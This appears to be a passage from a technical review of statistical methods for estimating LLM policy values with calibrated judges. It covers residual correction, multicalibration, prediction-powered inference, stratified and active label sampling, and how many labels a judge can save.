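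They also conclude that 16 labels from the new task are better used to refit the calibration than for their certificate. Refitting temperature scaling on those labels made the judge worse than no calibration in 9% of cases. They compare this with 34% for a two-parameter calibration from the old task. But temperature scaling from the old task made the judge worse in only 13% of cases, so the new labels themselves may have made little difference. The conclusion still holds for such small samples, because 16 pass-or-fail labels can detect a mean residual only if it is about 0.35 or more.

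### When errors cancel

Suppose the evaluator underrates 80% of the target policy's outputs by 0.05 and overrates the other 20% by 0.20. The mean residual is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0, so the test passes no matter how many labels the team collects. The estimated policy value is right only until the mix of outputs changes, as with the judge that overrated flattering answers and underrated terse ones.

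Afrin and Shihab give a more extreme case. A judge scores half of the answers 0.25 and the other half 0.75. On the new task the meaning of the scores is reversed, so 75% of the low-scored answers are correct and 25% of the high-scored ones are. The average score and the share of correct answers are both 0.5, so the mean residual is zero, even though the judge is off by 0.5 at both scores.

Landesberg and Narayan suggest computing the mean residual separately for each tenth of the scores. This would reveal the reversed judge, with residuals of +0.5 and −0.5, but it might not reveal the 80/20 case. If the overrated outputs make up 20% of every score band, the errors cancel within each band as well.

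The team then has to group outputs by something other than the score. With 100 labels, about 20 would be from the overrated kind, and their average residual of −0.20 would be about 4.5 standard errors from zero. In their survey, Liu and colleagues name three changes under which reward models lose accuracy: a new subject, a new level of difficulty and a new reasoning format. These are sensible groupings to start with, and the team can also group outputs by length, language and signs of flattery.

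Each extra group requires more labels and adds a chance of a false alarm. If 200 labels are split evenly into ten score bands, each band has 20. After a correction for ten tests, the smallest residual the check can detect in a given band with 80% power is 0.16. Detecting a residual of 0.05 with the same power in each band would take about 2,100 labels in total.

Multicalibration is the stronger guarantee behind these checks. A calibration function f is multicalibrated for a list of groups if, for every group g on the list and every predicted value v,

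E[Y − f | f = v, case in g] = 0,

up to a small tolerance. The groups may overlap, so the condition covers long answers, legal answers and answers in Spanish, and a long legal answer in Spanish belongs to all three. It rules out both examples above, provided that the overrated kind of output is on the list.

The benefit appears when the policy changes. Suppose the new mix of cases amounts to giving every case in group g an extra weight c_g, so that the importance weight of a case is the sum of the c_g for its groups. The new mean residual is then

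E[wε] = Σ c_g × E[ε for cases in g, 0 elsewhere] = 0,

where ε is the residual. The estimate is right for every such mix, without any refitting. A zero mean residual in each group would be enough for this. The extra requirement, that the residual is zero at each predicted value, protects a team that releases only outputs above some threshold, or a policy that produces more of the high-scoring answers within a group.

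The guarantee doesn't cover groups that nobody listed, or a change in what the scores mean within a group. It also needs a lot of data. Five groups and ten score bands make 50 cells. If the groups don't overlap, getting 20 labels in each cell takes at least 1,000 labels, and the standard error per cell would still be 0.045.

### How many hard cases will a random sample contain?

If 2% of traffic is hard, a random sample of 100 labels contains two hard cases on average, but has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of containing none. The sample needs 149 labels to have a 95% chance of containing at least one.

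One hard case isn't much evidence either. Suppose the sample contains m hard cases and the evaluator judges all of them correctly. If its true error rate on hard cases is p, the probability of this perfect record is (1 − p)ᵐ. Setting that to 5% gives the highest error rate that the data don't rule out at the usual confidence level, which is about 3/m once m is larger than about 20. For a random sample the results are:

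| Random labels | Hard cases expected | Chance of none | Error rate still possible after a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 13% | 78% |
| 500 | 10 | 0.004% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 20 | below 0.001% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 100 | below 0.001% | 3% |

Not knowing the evaluator's error on hard cases hardly matters for the policy value when those cases are rare. If they make up 2% of outputs and the evaluator overrates each one by 0.5, the error in the average is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. It matters when hard cases are dangerous, such as questions about drug doses, because a developer then needs to know the error rate on those cases. It also matters when developers optimise a policy against the evaluator, because overrated answers then become more common. If they reach 30% of outputs, the error in the average grows to 0.15.

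A team that can recognise the hard cases in advance needs 100 labels to reach the last row of the table, instead of 5,000.

### How to define difficulty

Looking for hard cases only among those on which the evaluator is unsure, such as those with scores near 0.5, is circular because it relies on the evaluator's own confidence to locate its errors. Suppose the evaluator is unsure about 200 answers, of which it gets 60 wrong, and confident about 800, of which it gets 40 wrong. A team that labels only the unsure answers can find at most 60 of the 100 errors. The other 40 are the most likely to cause harm, since people are unlikely to review a confident verdict. A random sample of 100 confident answers would contain five errors on average, enough to show that the problem exists.

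Facts about the task avoid the circularity because one can record them before running the evaluator. Examples are the level of an exam, the number of steps in a proof or the language of the question. But these describe how hard the task is for the policy, which may have little to do with how hard the answer is to judge. The critics that Shan and colleagues trained had lower errors on difficult competition problems than on familiar ones, perhaps because they could safely predict failure. A flattering reply to a trivial question can be harder to judge correctly than an answer to either kind of problem.

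Disagreement between human experts is another measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the evaluator. It identifies cases that are ambiguous to people, but it misses answers that the evaluator overrates even though any expert would see they are wrong.

The most direct approach is to use labelled cases to learn which features make a case hard. The team splits its labelled cases in half, uses one half to find features that predict large squared residuals, and checks on the other half whether cases with those features have larger errors. The split is essential because, with enough features, some group will have large errors by chance. This method can learn only from the kinds of error that appear in the labelled cases.

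Any measure of difficulty that works without labels should have to pass tests like the two that *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) describes for judges that rate documents from 1 to 5. Its measure is the width of a prediction set, the range of human ratings that are plausible given the judge's rating. The first test is whether this width correlates with the judge's actual error. The second is whether two judges' widths for the same documents correlate, since a difficult document should get a wide set from both.

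The first test is more convincing, because two judges can share a blind spot. This measure can also count hard cases as easy. The method finds a single gap between judge and human ratings that most calibration cases don't exceed, then includes every rating within that gap of the judge's rating. With a gap of 1, a rating of 3 gives the set {2, 3, 4}, and a rating of 5 gives {4, 5}. For a given gap, the set's width depends only on how close the judge's rating is to either end of the scale, so a document that the judge confidently and wrongly rates 5 counts as one of the easiest.

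## Which examples should be labelled, and how can the estimate be corrected?

The random sample of target outputs that a team labels to test for bias can also remove the bias. The team averages the calibrated scores of all N outputs, then adds the mean residual of the n labelled ones:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ f(Sᵢ) + (1/n) Σ [Yⱼ − f(Sⱼ)].

The first term averages E[f(S)] over all the samples the team could have drawn, and the second averages E[Y] − E[f(S)], so their sum averages E[Y], the true policy value. This holds for any evaluator, however poor, as long as the team fixed f before drawing the labelled sample. In the flattering-answers example, calibration on plain answers gives 0.70 and the mean residual is −0.08, so the corrected estimate averages 0.62.

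A poor evaluator makes the corrected estimate noisy instead of biased. When N is much larger than n, the standard error is the standard deviation of the residuals divided by √n. If the labels have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the residuals 0.2, then 100 labels give a standard error of 0.020. Without the evaluator, the same precision would take 225 labels. But if the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.4, averaging the labels without the evaluator would give a smaller standard error.

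The correction fails when the labelled outputs aren't a random sample of the target policy's outputs. Labels on the old policy's plain answers have a mean residual of zero, so adding that mean leaves the estimate at 0.70. The correction also can't fix labels from the wrong raters. It adjusts only the average and leaves each answer's score unchanged, so a rule that releases answers scoring above 0.75 makes the same mistakes as before.

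If f is fitted by isotonic regression to the same labels used for the correction, its residuals on those labels average zero, so the correction is always zero. Landesberg and Narayan avoid this by computing each residual with a function fitted to the other labels. They also refit the calibration on up to 2,000 resampled datasets to measure its uncertainty. For three policies on which the original calibration held, their 95% intervals then contained the true value 93% to 99% of the time. Intervals that treated the calibration as exact contained it only 15% to 52% of the time.

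### Prediction-powered inference

Statisticians now call this method prediction-powered inference (PPI), after a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) also describes PPI++, a version that adjusts how much the predictions contribute. Its estimate is

average label + λ × (average score of the unlabelled outputs − average score of the labelled outputs).

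Suppose the labelled outputs happen to score 0.05 higher than the rest. With λ = 0.6, PPI++ lowers the average label by 0.03 to allow for this. Setting λ to 0 ignores the evaluator, and setting it to 1 gives plain PPI. With the best λ and plenty of unlabelled outputs, the variance is

(1 − ρ²) × Var(Y) / n,

where ρ is the correlation between scores and labels. At ρ = 0.7, 100 labels do the work of 196. At ρ = 0.4 they do the work of only 119.

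Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods with Rogan-Gladen, which corrects the estimate using the judge's error rates. They prove that fitting a calibration function and adding the residual correction gives the lowest possible variance for large samples. When the judge and the oracle both give a pass or fail, PPI++ with the best λ matches that variance. Plain PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan-Gladen a higher one still. With graded scores, a flexible calibration function can have a lower variance than PPI++, which allows only a straight line.

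They then tested the methods on 414 to 494 user votes for each of three pairs of chatbots, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. A random 10% of the votes served as labels. The 90% intervals compared as follows:

| Method | Interval width | Capture rate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts, uncorrected | not comparable | 0% to nearly 100% |
| Calibration function with residual correction, or PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 | about 90% |
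| Plain PPI | 0.35–0.44 | somewhat above 90% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 | 100% |

The comparison leaves out the plain average of the labels. With 41 to 49 labels and a win rate near 0.5, that average would have an interval about 0.25 wide, so using the judges apparently saved no labels. The error rates that Chen and colleagues report imply a ρ² of only about 0.2 for even the best judge, so it could have saved at most a fifth of the labels. Estimating the correction from so few labels can easily add enough error to cancel that saving.

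The ranking of methods also assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample. Chen and colleagues leave shifts between the labelled set and the target to future work, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier finding that Rogan-Gladen does better when the share of correct answers changes. The lay summary of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes calibration as only "often, though not always" more reliable.

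### Dividing labels between easy and hard cases

A random sample spends most of its labels on easy cases, where each label adds little. Suppose 90% of outputs are easy, with a residual standard deviation of 0.1, and 10% are hard, with 0.4. A team that can tell them apart can sample each group separately and combine the two mean residuals in the proportions 0.9 and 0.1. The standard error of the policy value is then

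√(0.9² × 0.1² / n_easy + 0.1² × 0.4² / n_hard).

It is smallest when each group's labels are proportional to its share of outputs times its standard deviation, a rule called Neyman allocation. Here the products are 0.09 and 0.04, so 200 labels split into about 138 and 62:

| Easy labels | Hard labels | Standard error, policy value | Standard error, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 20 | 0.011 | 0.089 |
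| 138 | 62 | 0.009 | 0.051 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
| 50 | 150 | 0.013 | 0.033 |

Matching the precision of the second row would take 296 labels if they were split in proportion to the groups' sizes. A team that also cares about the hard cases themselves might prefer the third row, which is nearly as good for estimating the policy value.

The best split depends on standard deviations that the team has to guess or estimate. If both were really 0.2, the 138/62 split would give a standard error of 0.0155, compared with 0.0141 for the proportional split. The increase in standard error is larger if a team gives very few labels to cases that look easy but aren't.

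*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such refinements add to a simple procedure. The procedure sorts outputs into ten bins by score, labels the same fraction of each bin, and averages the labels, weighting each bin by its size. The tests covered three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems, with a quarter of each pool labelled in the main comparisons. Adding the best fixed linear score correction within each bin reduced the mean squared error by only another 1% to 5%, because outputs in the same bin have nearly the same score and the correction depends on score differences.

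Unequal allocation sometimes helped more, but it increased the error where scores were confident and human judgements varied. Liu and colleagues also tried learning the split from a pilot round of labels. A cautious version, which pulled the learned split towards one based on scores alone, reduced the error for 17 of the 19 question-answering systems but helped in only one of eight settings on the preference data.

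Reusing pilot labels can also bias the estimate. Suppose 90% of the outputs in a bin are correct and the team labels five of them as a pilot. If all five are correct, which happens 59% of the time, the bin looks uniform and the team labels no more. Otherwise, it labels another 45. The estimate stays at 100% when the pilot finds no errors, but the extra labels pull it back towards 90% when the pilot finds some, so it averages 95%. The team could avoid this bias by always labelling a few more outputs in every bin and leaving the pilot labels out of the estimate. When Liu and colleagues pooled the two rounds for the question-answering systems, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time.

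### Active sampling

Active sampling extends the same idea to single outputs. The team gives each output i its own probability πᵢ of getting a label, usually higher where the evaluator seems unsure, and then divides each labelled residual by that probability:

V̂ = (1/N) Σ [f(Sᵢ) + (Lᵢ/πᵢ)(Yᵢ − f(Sᵢ))],

where Lᵢ is 1 if output i gets a label and 0 otherwise. Since Lᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ, Lᵢ/πᵢ averages 1 and each residual counts once on average. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary PPI, which uses predictions to improve the estimate but not to choose the labels.

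Averaging the residuals without accounting for the labelling probabilities brings selection bias back. In the earlier split of 10,000 outputs, each easy output has a 1.5% chance of being labelled and each hard one a 6.2% chance. Suppose the mean residual is zero on easy outputs and −0.20 on hard ones. Hard outputs make up 10% of the total, so the right correction is 0.1 × (−0.20) = −0.02. But they receive 31% of the labels, so the plain average of the residuals is −0.062, which makes the estimate 0.042 too low. More labels chosen in the same way would not remove this bias. The team has to record each probability when it draws the sample, because it can't recover the probabilities from the labels alone.

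When the labelling probabilities are recorded, a bad guess about which outputs are hard makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The evaluator's own confidence is therefore safer to use here than in a search for hard cases. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) cites a method by Gligorić and colleagues that uses the confidence a language model states in words to choose which examples to label.

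The loss of precision can be severe, though. Suppose the evaluator is so confident about an answer that it has only a 0.1% chance of being labelled. If it is labelled, it stands for 1,000 outputs, so a residual of −0.9 would lower the estimated policy value by 0.09. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) reports an experiment in which active sampling did worse than uniform sampling because some probabilities were extreme. It proposes blending the two methods' probabilities, with more weight on uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are poor. In the example above, the uniform probability for 200 labels is 2%, so an equal blend gives the answer a 1.05% chance of being labelled, and the same residual lowers the estimate by only 0.009. Giving an output no chance of being labelled would break the positivity assumption.

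Even a well-designed sampler may not beat simple proportional sampling within score bins. Liu and colleagues adapted the robust method to their 19 question-answering systems. It beat uniform sampling with the same pilot labels on 18 of them, but beat proportional sampling on only four.

### What to do about a new policy

When a calibration may not suit a new policy, the team can correct the average, refit the calibration, add features, report wider intervals or decline to report a value. These options need different kinds of coverage:

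| Option | What the labels have to cover |
|---|---|
| Residual correction | A random sample of the new policy's outputs |
| Recalibration for each policy | The same, with enough labels across the range of scores |
| Extra features, such as length | Every combination of score and features that the new policy produces |
| Conformal intervals with importance weights | Every kind of case the new policy produces, none of them too rare |
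| Ranking without a value | Nothing beyond the old labels, if the policies' mean residuals are similar |

Recalibration is the better choice when people will use individual scores. With 100 labels, recalibration and the residual correction give similar policy values, but only recalibration can lower the scores of overrated answers while raising others. But it can't distinguish between two kinds of answer that get the same score.

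Extra features can correct the estimate without labels from the new policy, but only if they capture what changed. For example, adding length as a feature doesn't help if the new policy's answers are more flattering but the same length. A feature that measures flattery also fails if the calibration set contains no flattering answers, because the fitted function then has to extrapolate.

Conformal intervals give a range for each output's label, using a single gap as in the earlier prediction sets for judges' ratings. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* extends this by giving each residual an importance weight. The method also weights the new case, treating its unknown residual as infinitely large.

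The earlier calibration set has 90 easy answers and 10 hard ones, while the target has equal numbers of each. The labelled weights add up to 100, and a new hard answer has a weight of 5, which is 4.8% of the new total of 105. This is just under the 5% that a 95% interval can leave out, so the interval is finite, but it has to be as wide as the largest residual in the set. With only five hard answers in the set, the new one's weight would be 10, or 9.1% of the total, and the interval would cover the whole scale. An interval this wide is a useful warning that coverage is thin. The guarantee fails under a mapping shift or when the weights are badly estimated. It also applies only on average across cases, so the capture rate on hard cases can be lower.

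By default, Landesberg and Narayan decline to report a policy's value when its mean residual differs significantly from zero. They note that a team could instead add the mean residual to the estimate, but they prefer recalibration because adding the residual corrects only the mean. This seems too strict for a team that needs only the policy value, because correcting the mean is enough and the audit labels already make that possible.

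Correcting only after a failed test can also be less accurate than always correcting. Suppose the true mean residual is −0.04 and its standard error is 0.02. The test misses the bias almost half the time, so the typical error is 0.031, compared with 0.020 for always correcting. If the true mean residual is zero, testing first is better, with a typical error of 0.011 against 0.020. Always correcting is therefore the better choice for a team that expects new policies to differ from the old one.

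Declining to report a value doesn't make the ranking safe either, as the example of the flattering policy showed.

### How many labels can a judge save?

In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) study evaluations where the judge and the oracle both mark each output as right or wrong. They prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the oracle on at least half of the model's outputs, but on no larger a share than the model gets right. They also prove that no unbiased estimator that uses only randomly sampled labels and judge scores can beat PPI with the best λ. Under these conditions, the judge can at most double the effective number of labels, even if it scores unlimited outputs.

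An example shows why a judge with 90% agreement saves so few labels. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and the judge disagrees with the oracle on 10. In the best case, the judge catches all 10 wrong answers but also fails 10 right ones, so half of its failing verdicts are wrong. This gives ρ² = 0.44, so 100 labels combined with the judge's verdicts give an estimate about as precise as 180 labels alone. If the judge instead passes everything, it still agrees with the oracle on 90 answers, but ρ is 0 and it saves no labels.

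The condition a ≤ b is meant for new models that may be better than the judge, on tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. A better judge can reduce the number of labels needed by more. For example, if it makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two times to four. Graded judge scores don't remove the limit, although Dorner and colleagues prove this only for PPI, not for every unbiased estimator.

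The actual savings in labels were usually smaller. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no judgements doubled the effective number of labels only when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. With graded scores, the gain slightly exceeded two for one stronger model. Sampling each MMLU subject separately gave similar results. When Claude judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two in only 6 of 57 subjects. Newer judges may do better on these tests, but the theorem still applies when a team evaluates a model that outperforms its judge.

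### The 14-fold cost reduction

Landesberg and Narayan report a far larger saving. They ranked five policies on about 5,000 prompts with 99% of pairs in the right order, at one fourteenth of the cost of labelling every answer. Their oracle was GPT-5, at about $0.0022 per label, and their judge cost about a sixteenth as much. Using their prices, other designs compare as follows:

| Design | Oracle labels | Total cost | Reduction |
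|---|---|---|---|
| Label every answer | 25,000 | $55.00 | none |
| Judge every answer, calibrate on one policy | 250 | $4.05 | 14-fold |
| The same, plus 200 audit labels for each other policy | 1,050 | $5.81 | 9-fold |
| The same, with 780 audit labels instead of 200 | 3,370 | $10.91 | 5-fold |
| Label 250 answers per policy, no judge | 1,250 | $2.75 | 20-fold |

The last row explains most of the gap between the two papers. By this measure, a small random sample without a judge saves even more, because the baseline uses far more labels than an estimate needs. Dorner and colleagues ask how many labels a team needs for the same precision, which the 14-fold figure doesn't measure. For $4.05, a team could label 368 answers from each policy without using the judge. Landesberg and Narayan's experiments don't include that option, so it isn't clear whether it would rank the policies better than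 using the judge.

Reusing one calibration for five policies also contributes to the saving. The theorem doesn't cover this reuse, because the estimates are unbiased only if each policy's mean residual is zero. Checking that requires labels, which the 14-fold figure doesn't include. Landesberg and Narayan say that audits add 10% to 20% to the cost at first, which would buy about 50 to 90 labels for each of the other four policies. Detecting a bias of 0.02 takes about 780. Sharing a calibration does help with ranking policies, because much of its sampling error is common to all of them and cancels in comparisons.

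The measure of success also differs. Ranking five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful, is easier than estimating their values. Without any labels, the uncalibrated judge already ordered 91% of pairs correctly on average. The calibrated method averaged 94% across all settings, and the 99% figure comes from one favourable setting.

The two papers also use different kinds of label. GPT-5 gave graded scores, whereas the theorem's main limit applies to right-or-wrong labels. Two language models from the same company may also agree more than a judge and a human expert would. A higher correlation would reduce the number of labels needed, but a 14-fold reduction at equal precision would require a ρ² of 0.93.

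### Dividing the budget between labels and scores

A team also has to decide how much to spend on scores and how much on labels. If A is the variance of the calibrated scores and B the variance of the residuals, the estimate's variance is roughly A/N + B/n. For a fixed budget, this is smallest when

n/N = √[(B/A) × (cost of a score / cost of a label)].

If A and B are equal and a label costs 16 times as much as a score, the team should label one output in four. Landesberg and Narayan call this a square-root law. Their equivalent check is to compare labels' share of the variance with their share of the spending. If the share of the variance is larger, the team should buy more labels.

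Their cheapest design fails this check. With 5% of answers labelled in their experiment with 1,000 prompts, calibration uncertainty made up about 90% of the variance, or nine times as much as everything else. But for a single policy at their prices, spending on labels is only 0.8 times spending on scores. The formula suggests labelling about 17% of the answers instead.

Extra scores can replace labels only up to a point, because they don't reduce the B/n term. If the residual standard deviation is 0.2, a standard error of 0.01 requires labels on at least 400 randomly chosen answers from the target policy. Detecting a difference of 0.02 between two policies 80% of the time requires about 1,570 labels per policy. Labelling both policies' answers to the same prompts halves that number if their residuals have a correlation of 0.5.
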